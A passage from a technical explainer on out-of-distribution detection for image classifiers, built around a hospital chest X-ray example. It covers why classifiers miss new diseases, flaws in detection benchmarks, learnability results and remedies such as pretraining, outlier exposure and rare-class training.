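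But sometimes the images overlap. Suppose 30% of collapsed lungs are so slight that their X-rays are indistinguishable from healthy ones. Even the best possible detector then has an AUROC of only 0.85, since it ranks 70% of the cases correctly and does no better than chance on the rest. At a 5% false alarm rate, it catches at most 71.5% of collapsed lungs. No change to the classifier or the detector can raise these figures. The hospital would need other evidence, such as a CT scan.

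### Information that the classifier has dropped

In other cases the image clearly shows the difference, but the classifier discards it. Suppose two measurements describe an X-ray: x₁, the haziness of the lung, and x₂, the strength of a thin line near its edge. Both have a standard deviation of 1. x₁ averages 0 in healthy lungs and 6 in lungs with pneumonia, while x₂ averages 0 in both. In collapsed lungs, x₁ averages 0, as in healthy lungs, but x₂ averages 6.

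The two measurements together can separate collapsed lungs from healthy ones almost perfectly, since d = 6. However, x₂ doesn't help distinguish pneumonia from health, so the classifier may keep only x₁. Collapsed and healthy lungs then have identical features, the AUROC between them is 0.5, and the classifier predicts "no finding" as confidently as it does for a healthy patient.

A network may also keep a little information about the dropped measurement. If its feature is x₁ + 0.1x₂, collapsed lungs have a d of about 0.6 and the AUROC is 0.66. Someone who sees only the scores can't distinguish this case from a disease whose measurements overlap with those of healthy patients.

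Classifiers discard information about both unrelated inputs and new classes, but a new class usually differs from the known ones in fewer ways, so all the differences are more likely to be lost. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a network keeps each property of an image with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. If a photo of a cat differs from a chest X-ray in fifty properties, the chance of losing all fifty is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If an X-ray of a new disease differs from the familiar ones in only two, the chance of losing both is 81%. Real networks don't drop properties at random, however, and one trained on a single kind of image may drop exactly those that distinguish the cat from an X-ray.

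Li and colleagues gave a clear example of a network dropping information that would distinguish a new class. They trained it on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes can learn to tell cats from dogs, so the pictures do contain the difference. This network only had to separate an animal from two vehicles, and the features that separated cats from vehicles also separated dogs from them.

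Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to measure how much information is missing in larger networks. They trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet classifiers to separate familiar images from OOD ones, using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. They then tested the oracle on new images from the same two sources and treated the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error, meaning error that no detector using those features could remove.

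The oracle also failed to separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections. The error fell only slowly as models got larger. With features from the largest version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, the irreducible error was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle could draw only flat boundaries through the features, and a more flexible one might have found differences it missed. The test also can't show whether the network dropped the information or the photographs never contained it. Finding out would require training a second oracle on the images themselves.

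Information can also disappear before the image reaches any network. Cao and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 64 by 64 pixels for the autoencoders, to save computing time. At that size a small nodule may cover only a pixel or two.

### No examples of what is missing

Even if the features contain the difference, a detector has to find it. Suppose the network computes 100 independent features, each following N(0, 1) for ordinary X-rays, and a new disease raises one of them by 2. If we knew which feature would change and in which direction, a detector using that feature alone would have an AUROC of 0.92. If we knew the feature but not the direction, the detector would have to treat high and low values alike, and its AUROC would be about 0.86.

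Without examples of the disease, there is no way to tell in advance which feature it will change or in which direction. The natural choice is to square all the features and add them up, as the Mahalanobis score does when the features are uncorrelated. The AUROC would be 0.70 with ten features but is only 0.58 with 100, because random variation in the 99 irrelevant features hides the change in the one that matters. The same sum works almost perfectly for an unrelated input that shifts all 100 features by 2. It is therefore better suited to large, widespread differences than to the small, local ones that a new disease tends to cause.

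Li and colleagues also measured this effect. For each OOD collection, they restricted the Mahalanobis score to the feature directions that worked best for that collection, which they could identify because they had the OOD images. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. With a Vision Transformer, a common type of image network, it recovered nearly all of the performance that the oracle showed was recoverable.

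The best directions for detecting one collection did not suit the others. When Li and colleagues chose 32 directions to detect ImageNet-OOD, one network got better at detecting that collection but worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. A developer therefore needs OOD examples to choose the directions, and may choose badly if those examples are unlike the OOD inputs the classifier will receive.

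Cao and colleagues' experiment fits this account. Their detectors had examples of one unseen disease, but these did not help enough with the other three. An enlarged heart and a nodule change different parts of an X-ray. However, without an oracle for those X-rays, nobody can say how much of the failure came from the choice of examples and how much from overlap or dropped information.

### Why the classifier's doubt is a poor substitute

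Detectors lack examples of new inputs, so many use the classifier's uncertainty instead, on the assumption that it will be uncertain about anything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues showed that classifiers are also uncertain about familiar photographs that show several objects, and are confident about many new inputs. Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors using logit-based scores accepted an average of more than 60% of OOD images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones (FPR@95).

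Gutbrod and colleagues found, for example, that a classifier of surgical instruments had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled familiar images as graspers, but 94% when it gave the same label to images of robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which showed other instruments. The features of the new images lay mostly near the grasper class, which seems to have been the default for instruments that didn't fit any other class.

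Epistemic uncertainty seems better suited to the task, but it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. Consider a model that predicts w · x, where w is an unknown weight with a variance of 1 before training, and the noise in the data also has a variance of 1. After n training examples in which x² averages 1, the variance of w is 1 / (1 + n), and the variance of the prediction at a new input is

x² / (1 + n)

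At x = 3, which is rare in the training data, the model's uncertainty is 1 after eight examples and 0.01 after 899, even though the input is equally unusual in both cases.

If we add a second feature that is always 0 in the training data, the data give no information about its weight, so the weight's variance stays at 1. An input with a value of 3 on that feature therefore keeps a variance of 9, however much data we collect. Some unrelated inputs may be like this. A new disease is more likely to be an unusual combination of features that often vary in ordinary X-rays, and more data remove the uncertainty about such combinations.

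More training data made Li and colleagues' small Bayesian classifier a worse detector because it narrowed the range of weights the classifier considered plausible. The classifier estimated that range only for the last layer of an ImageNet network.

Hong and colleagues split epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. "Model uncertainty" refers to a poor match between the model and its training data, and "distributional uncertainty" refers to a mismatch between a new input and those data. A detector needs to measure distributional uncertainty, but many of the methods in their survey learn only from in-distribution data and do not explicitly represent this uncertainty.

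### What learning theory rules out

In ordinary classification, theory offers a reassuring guarantee: if a class of models is not too flexible, enough examples will lead to nearly the best model in it, whatever the data look like. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether anything similar holds for detectors. They assume that all the training examples are ID, and that afterwards a share α of the inputs comes from an OOD distribution. If the known classes count as one, a detector's risk is

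risk = (1 − α) × share of ID inputs rejected + α × share of OOD inputs accepted

Detection is learnable, in their sense, if a single procedure gets ever closer to the lowest possible risk as the training data grow, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration and every α.

When the scores of ordinary and new inputs overlap, no single threshold is best for every proportion α of new inputs. Suppose scores follow N(0, 1) for ordinary inputs and N(2, 1) for new ones. If half of the inputs are new, the best threshold is 1 and the risk is 15.9%. If only 1% are new, the best threshold is about 3.3 and the risk is just under 1%. A detector trained only on ordinary inputs has no information about α and must settle on one threshold. If it chooses 1, its risk is still 15.9% when 1% of inputs are new, about seventeen times the best possible.

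This result depends on α, the share of OOD inputs, being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite some overlap if α is known in advance. Learnable then means only that the detector's risk approaches the lowest possible risk, which may still be high.

Fang and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if no input could come from both distributions, at least for detectors of limited flexibility that can accept infinitely many different inputs. For standard fully connected networks, they show that detection is learnable in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, and no hospital could collect a meaningful share of them. Fang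 and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), so the choice of threshold is not the only obstacle.

Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen the result by showing that detection remains impossible in general even if the detector can be arbitrarily flexible. They also let the number of training examples depend on the distributions instead of fixing it in advance. Detection still fails because any finite training set omits some images. Accepting an omitted image is risky because an OOD distribution might produce it every time, but rejecting it is also risky because it might be a rare ordinary image.

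They also show that no procedure can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) in all such cases. If 10% of inputs are OOD, that limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% risk of accepting every input. Their proof disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists within a class of models that is learnable in the ordinary sense.

Further assumptions make detection possible again. Each row of the table adds something to the assumption that no input can come from both distributions.

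| Added assumption | Is detection learnable? | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | none |
| a gap of known size between ID and OOD inputs | yes | accept whatever lies within the gap's width of a training example |
| ID or OOD inputs have a smooth density, with a known limit on how sharply it changes | yes | accept small regions around training examples, or regions where ID inputs are dense |
| every blend of two ID inputs is also ID | not with two or more measurements | none |
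| the same, and ID inputs have a density | yes, but with no advance limit on the data needed | accept every blend of training examples |

If there is a gap or the density is smooth, and the ID inputs lie within a region of known size, one can also say in advance how many examples are enough.

The gap condition explains much of why a collapsed lung is harder to detect than a cat. Photographs of cats probably lie far from all chest X-rays. Lung collapse ranges from complete to barely visible, so there may be no gap between X-rays of collapsed and healthy lungs. Even when a gap exists, a small one requires many more balls than a large one, because the procedure has to cover the ID region with balls whose width is limited by the gap. In ten dimensions, halving their radius multiplies the number needed by about 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

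Smoothness is a more promising assumption for new diseases. It rules out OOD inputs clustering next to ordinary ones, so a detector that rejects inputs at the sparse edges of the ordinary data makes few mistakes. The assumption about blends seems unrealistic for images, because averaging two patients' X-rays pixel by pixel produces an image unlike any real patient's X-ray.

Fang and colleagues also prove that if there are only finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each one, a single detector is close to the best both on ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. They show that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds, given enough training data, if a gap separates ID from OOD inputs and the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region. They left open whether near-OOD detection is feasible, and Garov and Chaudhuri's smoothness results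 partly answer that question.

These impossibility theorems all concern the worst case, which includes contrived distributions, such as a disease that always produces the same image. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data are more regular. The hospital's detector could therefore still work, but its success depends on an assumption about diseases it has never encountered, which no number of ordinary X-rays can confirm.

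### Exceptions

New kinds of familiar-looking input are usually the hardest to detect, but not always. This pattern is partly a matter of definition, since researchers often describe near-OOD as the more challenging category. Gutbrod and colleagues provide a better test because they sorted their collections by content. On tumour cells, all 24 methods had a higher AUROC for far-OOD than for near-OOD images, and on brain scans, 22 did. On surgical images, only five did, and the other 19 found far-OOD images harder to detect. The softmax score, for example, had an AUROC of 0.50 on near-OOD surgical images and 0.33 on far-OOD ones.

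The difficulty also depends on the detector. Abdi and colleagues also tested Glow, the density model that assigns higher probability to house numbers than to photographs. Its average AUROC was 0.56 on held-back classes and 0.35 on images from other collections, which means it usually scored the distant images as more familiar than images of known classes. With their own detector, distant images were harder to detect than held-back classes only in the test on Covid-19 X-rays. The distant images in that test included a second collection of chest X-rays, which may have lowered the score, although swapping the roles of the two collections caused no trouble.

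Corruption can be harder to detect than novelty too, as the low scores on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images showed.

Unrelated images can also be hard to detect when they fit one of the classifier's classes. The surgical classifier had a class for frames without instruments, and it put one far-OOD collection, pictures of polyps inside the bowel, in that class with more confidence than it had for familiar images. The hospital's classifier has a similar class, "no finding", and might confidently assign a knee X-ray to it because the image shows neither pneumonia nor effusion.

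## Do benchmark scores show that a detector recognises novelty?

To test a detector, researchers usually take familiar images from one collection and outliers from another. For example, a detector for an ImageNet classifier might have to separate ImageNet photographs from pictures of plants that ImageNet lacks. The collections differ in their classes, and often also in camera, resolution, compression and style, because different people gathered them for different purposes. A detector can get a high AUROC by responding to any of these differences.

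Suppose the hospital tests its detector on images of collapsed lungs from another hospital. Let x₁ measure the image grain typical of the other hospital's machine, and let x₂ measure a faint sign of the collapse. Both follow N(0, 1) for healthy chests at the first hospital. The other machine raises x₁ by 3, and a collapsed lung raises x₂ by 0.5. The table gives the AUROC of two detectors at separating these images from images of healthy chests at the first hospital.

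| Test images | Detector using x₁ + x₂ | Detector using x₂ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs, other hospital | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Collapsed lungs, first hospital | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Healthy chests, other hospital | 0.93 | 0.50 |

If a benchmark had only the first row, x₁ + x₂ would rank far ahead, although it is worse at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays from the hospital's own machine. Cao and colleagues took their unseen chest diseases from the same collection as the familiar X-rays, so an image's source did not indicate whether its disease was unseen. No detector clearly beat chance on that test.

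### Known classes among the outliers

Some outlier sets also contain familiar objects. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the sets commonly used with ImageNet. Excluding unclear cases, they found that 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species and 41.6% from SSB-hard showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sometimes the classes overlapped, like "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet, and sometimes the object was incidental, like a plane in a picture of the sky.

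When images labelled as outliers contain familiar objects, a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. If 57% of the outliers are familiar in this way, and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, even a perfect detector has an FPR@95 of about 54%. Better classifiers can score worse as a result. In a picture of a flying fox, a Vision Transformer recognised the oranges in the background, and its confidence counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

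With a Vision Transformer, removing the familiar objects from the Species sample lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 percentage points for the softmax score and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The familiar objects had therefore made both methods look worse and hidden part of the difference between them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", and checked each of its 5,879 images themselves. The images are divided into 64 classes, so researchers can see which kinds of object a detector fails on. The best combination they found, a Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seals can be told apart from sea lions, since a Vision Transformer trained on a larger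 set of classes that includes fur seals correctly named 92% of the fur seals.

Detectors that did well on photographs did not always do well on much simpler images. Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of synthetic images, such as plain black or white pictures, and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis score and ViM each failed several sets on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one pretrained network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black image, while the softmax score rejected them all. A hospital that chose a detector only by its results on new diseases could get one that accepts black images from a broken machine.

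### Outliers from the same source

Most of NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so they may differ from it in more than their classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) avoids much of this difference by drawing outliers from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It leaves out every class that includes one of the 1,000 or falls within one. It also leaves out all living things, whose labels overlap irregularly ("herbivore" contains pictures of cattle), and classes that people can hardly tell apart, such as viola and violin. This leaves 31,807 images in 637 classes.

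They compared these new objects with the restyled known objects in ImageNet-R, using a separate image model to measure how far each picture lay from its closest match in ImageNet. At similar distances, newer detectors such as energy and ViM responded more strongly to the change of style than to the new class. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but it moved the photograph's ViM score by 38.4% in a ranking against the new objects.

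The newer detectors were barely better than the softmax score at detecting new objects. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky trace these detectors' better results on older benchmarks to images of familiar classes that the classifier gets wrong. The newer detectors accept more of these images, which raises the AUROC without catching any more outliers. This helps if the detector only has to find new classes, but hurts if it should also catch the classifier's mistakes.

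*ImageNet-OOD* and NINCO have different weaknesses. *ImageNet-OOD* has no animals, so it cannot include a case like the fur seal. It was also checked less thoroughly than NINCO. Its classes were chosen by looking at samples of 50 images, and the result was then reviewed for six hours.

### Learning the outlier set

Some detectors, including the Mahalanobis method that did best on the medical benchmarks, use example outliers to set their weights. Researchers usually fit such a detector on some images from an outlier set and test it on others from the same set. The detector can't score well just by memorising images, but it can still do so by learning to recognise that particular set.

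*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measures how much this matters. For each outlier set, Lee and Kang fitted the same kind of detector twice, once using half of that set, as is usual, and once using only the other outlier sets in the benchmark. They tested both fits on the remaining half of the set and called the difference in AUROC the inflation. The table shows averages over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

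| What the detector fits | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, whole set held out | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, whole set held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| weights for 13 summary measurements | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| weights for all the features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The first row shows a score based on distances to the class means, with nothing to tune. Fitting weights to all the features appears to improve on it by 0.098 on ImageNet, but only 0.025 of that gain remains when the outlier set is new to the detector. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector then does worse than the distance score. Its FPR@95 changes even more, rising from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100.

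This is not ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters memorises its training examples. When Lee and Kang increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, with the same 13 measurements as input, the held-out AUROC on ImageNet fell only from 0.902 to 0.898.

To identify what the detectors had learned, Lee and Kang fitted them to each image's distances to the class means, with and without sorting the distances. Suppose an X-ray from one outlier set has distances 9, 4 and 6 to pneumonia, effusion and no finding, and an X-ray from another set has 6, 9 and 4. A detector fitted on the first set could learn that images close to effusion are likely outliers, which would not help with the second. If the distances are sorted first, both lists become 4, 6, 9, and the detector has no information about which class is near. On ImageNet, the inflation was 0.031 with sorting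 and 0.083 without it. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.068 with sorting and 0.168 without it. The inflation was larger without sorting on all 17 networks.

For detectors that use a weighted sum, a short formula describes the loss:

separation lost = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

Here Δ is the shift in average features from the familiar images to the outlier set being tested, measured relative to the scatter of the features, and θ is the angle between that shift and the average shift of the other outlier sets. If the shift has length 2 and the angle is 60°, the separation falls from 2 to 1, and for bell-shaped scores the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the losses measured on ImageNet.

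Choosing a single constant on a benchmark's designated validation set, a common practice, caused practically no inflation in scores. But a detector whose score holds up when the outlier set changes isn't necessarily responding to novelty. All the outlier sets might share something that ImageNet lacks, such as heavier compression, and a detector could learn that. The test also can't identify a detector that responds to the camera without any fitting. And because the control varied only information about the known classes, the inflation may come as much from what the pictures show as from how they were recorded.

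### Altered images of known classes

OpenOOD, a shared set of benchmarks with common code, divides outlier sets into near and far. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images show known objects and look like ordinary ImageNet photographs, no detector can be expected to exceed an AUROC of about 0.79 on that set. Some of the apparent difficulty of near-OOD detection on ImageNet may therefore come from known objects mislabelled as outliers.

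A later version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), adds a "full-spectrum" setting, in which a detector must accept corrupted and restyled images of known classes while rejecting images of new classes. A detector therefore loses marks for flagging everything from an unfamiliar source. Every approach tested in *OpenOOD v1.5* performed considerably worse in this setting, including the energy score on ImageNet-200. Training on altered images helped in both the standard and full-spectrum settings.

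Gutbrod and colleagues object to merging altered and ordinary images because the resulting score mixes the ability to detect outliers with the ability to cope with changed images. Their medical benchmarks score the altered images separately. For the tumour cell classifier, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 on known cells recorded with other scanners, but 0.92 on the near-OOD images. Its sensitivity to scanners probably comes from the network's early layers, where changes in colour and texture are most visible. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on whether the hospital wants to refuse images from unfamiliar scanners, and a merged score would hide the information the hospital needs to decide.

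The same method reached only 0.65 on surgical images with smoke. The smoke was often away from the instruments that the classifier had to identify, so the network probably encoded little of it. Gutbrod and colleagues expect smoke to matter more for an organ classifier.

### Rankings that depend on the test

The best detector on one benchmark is often not the best on another. In Gutbrod and colleagues' comparison, feature-based methods did better on medical images, while methods based on logits or probabilities did better on ImageNet. A detector's performance also depends heavily on the network, even when the outliers are the same. Across Lee and Kang's 11 ImageNet networks, the energy score's average AUROC ranged from 0.525 to 0.904.

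Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on classifiers of small photographs. They used CLIP to sort outlier sets into near, middle and far. With a convolutional network trained from scratch, the energy score and the largest logit did best on near outliers, while scores based on angles or on distance to the decision boundary did best on far ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that some far outliers have unusually large features, which raise the logits but leave the angles unchanged. With a fine-tuned Vision Transformer, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a simplified description of the training features fits a new input. A training method that lets the network abstain brought the Mahalanobis score into some of the leading groups for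 far outliers.

Splitting outliers only into near and far can hide these changes. For the Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied for the lead on far outliers under a two-way split. Under the three-way split, one score led in the middle group and two others led in the far group. These rankings are less certain than they look because the tests did not correct for the large number of comparisons. With a correction, the average number of scores tied for the lead rose from 2.8 to 5.0.

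Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would work well for a network from the geometry of its training features, without using outliers. The method transferred well between two kinds of convolutional network. But on 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlist of scores did about as well as a random one of the same size.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that distance according to CLIP may not match difficulty for the classifier. A classifier that relies on texture may be confident about a "far" image that has the same texture as a known class, and a "near" image may be easy to detect if it lacks the cues that the classifier uses. The colon tissue classifier, which mistook textures for tissue far more often than it did chest X-rays, is a likely example. They suggest checking the groups against how well detectors perform on other networks, but did not do so. The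 equal-distance comparison in *ImageNet-OOD* also relies on an outside model, so the same doubt applies.

### What a test of all three kinds would need

A test for the hospital should vary the disease and the recording independently. Adding healthy X-rays from the other hospital is not enough. If the healthy X-rays in the earlier example are split evenly between the two hospitals but all the collapsed lungs come from the other one, the detector using x₁ + x₂ still has an AUROC of 0.78, ahead of 0.64 for x₂ alone. If the collapsed lungs are also split evenly, the AUROC for x₁ + x₂ drops to 0.57, while x₂ alone stays at 0.64, so the detector that responds to the disease ranks higher.

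Doctors would have to check the X-rays of new diseases for known diseases, because a patient with a collapsed lung may also have an effusion. The corrupted X-rays should show known diseases at several levels of blur and noise, with a record of whether the classifier still got each one right. The unrelated images should come from several sources and include knees and plain black frames as well as photographs. Any outliers used for tuning should differ from the test outliers in source and kind.

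The hospital should then set one threshold and report the share flagged in each group instead of a single average.

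## What makes new kinds of familiar-looking input easier to detect?

A detector can miss the collapsed lung because the classifier's features leave out the signs of it, or because they include them but the detector gives them no special weight. Training on a wider range of images can help with the first problem. Examples of outliers and the names of other classes can help with the second, and sometimes with both. None of these remedies helps if the X-ray itself looks the same as one of a healthy lung.

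### Broad pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on a large, varied collection of images before fine-tuning it, or training it further, on the task at hand. A network that has already learned to classify thousands of kinds of object has probably learned differences that the task does not require, such as those between cats and dogs.

This idea greatly improved results on a standard test in which a classifier trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 has to detect photographs from CIFAR-10. The best published AUROC had been about 0.85. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) reached 0.96 by fine-tuning a Vision Transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on CIFAR-100 and applying the Mahalanobis score. They also judged images by eye in a slightly easier version of the task and estimated their own AUROC at 0.96.

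Pretraining on that collection was not enough by itself. A convolutional network pretrained on the same images reached only 0.82, and a larger one reached 0.90. Fine-tuning mattered too. In an example Fort and colleagues plotted, the Vision Transformer separated the known classes before fine-tuning, but its outlier scores did not separate a new class from them. Pretraining may also help less when all the images are of one kind, since Yang and colleagues still had many false alarms on new classes with a fine-tuned DINOv2.

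Larger models and more pretraining data have not solved the problem either. Li and colleagues ran their oracle test on twelve models and found that the irreducible error on *ImageNet-OOD* fell only slowly with model size and stayed above 5% even for the largest.

The best of six ordinary detection scores did worse than the oracle at every size. Much of that gap came from irrelevant features, so increasing scale adds relevant information but does not identify which features are relevant. Combining several scores did not reliably solve this. Adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped some models detect textures, but gave no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on *ImageNet-OOD*.

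### Training on example outliers

If engineers have some outliers, they can use them in training. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, trains a classifier with K classes to spread its probability evenly over all of them when it receives an outlier:

loss = average of −log p_y over known images + α × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k over outliers

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, and α sets the weight given to outliers. With three classes, the second term for a single outlier is 1.10 if the classifier assigns each class a probability of one third, and 3.08 if it assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Training therefore discourages confident predictions on outliers, and the softmax score can then detect them.

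Another approach adds a class for "none of these", so the hospital's classifier would have four outputs instead of three. The probability of the fourth is the detection score, so detection no longer depends on the classifier being uncertain between pneumonia, effusion and no finding.

Both methods depend on how well the examples represent later outliers. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, using small photographs of other objects as examples. Detection improved on most collections of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from those photographs. Accuracy fell on ordinary images, and by more than 10% on known classes with a changed appearance. A likely reason is that the classifier had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly. For a hospital, this could mean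 missing more cases of pneumonia in X-rays from a different machine.

They also trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither class, since they resemble cups. It failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers. In this experiment, the "none of these" examples did not help the network detect a new class that resembles a known one, which is the case a hospital worries about.

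### Real examples of rare classes

Example outliers are most useful when they differ from the known classes in the same way that future outliers will. For *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) had such examples in the form of rare skin conditions. Their 14,427 cases came from 17 clinics, and each case had up to six photographs of a patient's skin. The 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of the cases. The other 199 each had fewer than 100 cases, some only one, which is too few to train a classifier to recognize them reliably.

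They split the rare conditions into separate groups for training, tuning and testing, so no rare condition in the test had appeared in training or tuning. The rare cases came from the same collection as the common ones, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising a different source.

| Training | AUROC on unseen rare conditions | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
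| no rare conditions, softmax score | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| one extra class for all rare conditions | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| one extra class for each rare condition | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| the same, with a loss for the whole group | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| five networks with that loss, pretrained in two different ways | 0.830 | 76.3% |

Outlier exposure helped very little. Grouping the 68 rare training conditions into a single extra class worked better, and giving each condition its own class worked better still. Roy and colleagues suggest that a network has difficulty fitting a single class to conditions with little in common. The detection score is the sum of the probabilities of all 68 rare classes, because a new condition in the test matches none of them exactly.

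The group loss in the fifth row trains that sum directly:

loss = −log p(exact condition) + λ × −log p(correct group)

The two groups are common and rare conditions. Suppose the network gives a rare case a probability of 0.2 for its own condition and 0.6 for the other rare conditions combined. The first term is −log 0.2, or 1.61, but the group term is only −log 0.8, or 0.22 before weighting, because most of the probability is in the right group. The best results came with λ = 0.1. With λ = 1, the AUROC fell to 0.713, below the result with no rare examples, and accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5%. For networks with other kinds of pretraining, the group loss improved detection, but accuracy on common conditions was 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points lower than with a single extra class.

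Detection improved as training included more rare conditions. With 17 conditions, the AUROC was 0.731, hardly above the 0.721 without any. It rose to 0.774 with 34 conditions, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. The number of cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111, so the benefit could come from greater variety or simply from more data. The weak result with 17 conditions may help explain why Cao and colleagues' detectors, which had examples of only one unseen chest disease, did not recognise the others.

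Even the best combination left a large overlap, with a false-positive rate of 61.4% at a true-positive rate of 95%. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rare examples would reduce accuracy on photographs from other clinics, which Li and colleagues' results suggest is a risk. But many hospitals have an archive of rare cases that they leave out of training, and the dermatology results suggest that using these cases is worthwhile even if they don't include the next unfamiliar disease.

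Examples help far more when they come from the classes to be detected. When Fort and colleagues gave their fine-tuned CIFAR-100 network one labelled image from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the AUROC rose from 0.96 to 0.987. With ten images per class, it was 0.995. But the classes are then no longer unseen, so the result shows how quickly a network can learn a new class once someone has noticed it.

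### Synthetic outliers

If there are no real examples, engineers can make artificial ones from the known classes. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, do this with features instead of images. They first train a classifier until the features of each class lie close to the class mean, and all the class means lie at about the same distance m from the overall centre. They then mix the features of two images from different classes:

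synthetic outlier = λ × features of one image + (1 − λ) × features of the other

A mixture of two class means lies closer to the centre than either mean. If the C class means are spread as evenly as possible, its distance from the centre is

m × √(1 − 2λ(1 − λ) × C/(C − 1))

An equal mixture lies at a distance of 0.5m with three classes and about 0.70m with a hundred. During further training, a small extra network learns to place such mixtures at these shorter distances, which changes the main network's features. The engineers then discard the extra network and use an ordinary detection score.

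The gains were small. On new classes close to CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.831, compared with 0.816 for the best method in the comparison that leaves a trained classifier unchanged. On ImageNet-200 it was 0.842, below the 0.848 that *COOkeD* lists for SCALE, which needs no retraining, on the same test with the same network design.

It is also unclear whether the method works for the intended reason. If unfamiliar images have shorter features, feature length should be a good detection score. It was the best score on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.924, but it reached only 0.431 on CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing. For CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues instead used a score based on the class probabilities.

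A more basic limit is the assumption that new classes lie between the known ones. Suppose again that x₁ measures the haziness of a lung and x₂ the thin line that marks a collapse. The known classes are healthy lungs, which average (0, 0), and lungs with pneumonia, which average (6, 0). Collapsed lungs are the new class and average (0, 6). Every mixture of the two known averages has x₂ = 0, so the synthetic outliers don't train the network to use x₂. They could help it detect a disease that looks like mild pneumonia, but not one whose only sign is absent from the known classes.

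### Comparing images with words

Class names are another source of information about new classes. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions, can use these names because it has both an image encoder and a text encoder. They turn an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into lists of numbers of the same length. The cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how well the image and phrase match. To classify an image, CLIP computes this cosine for the name of every class, multiplies the cosines by 100 and applies softmax. This requires no training images from the task.

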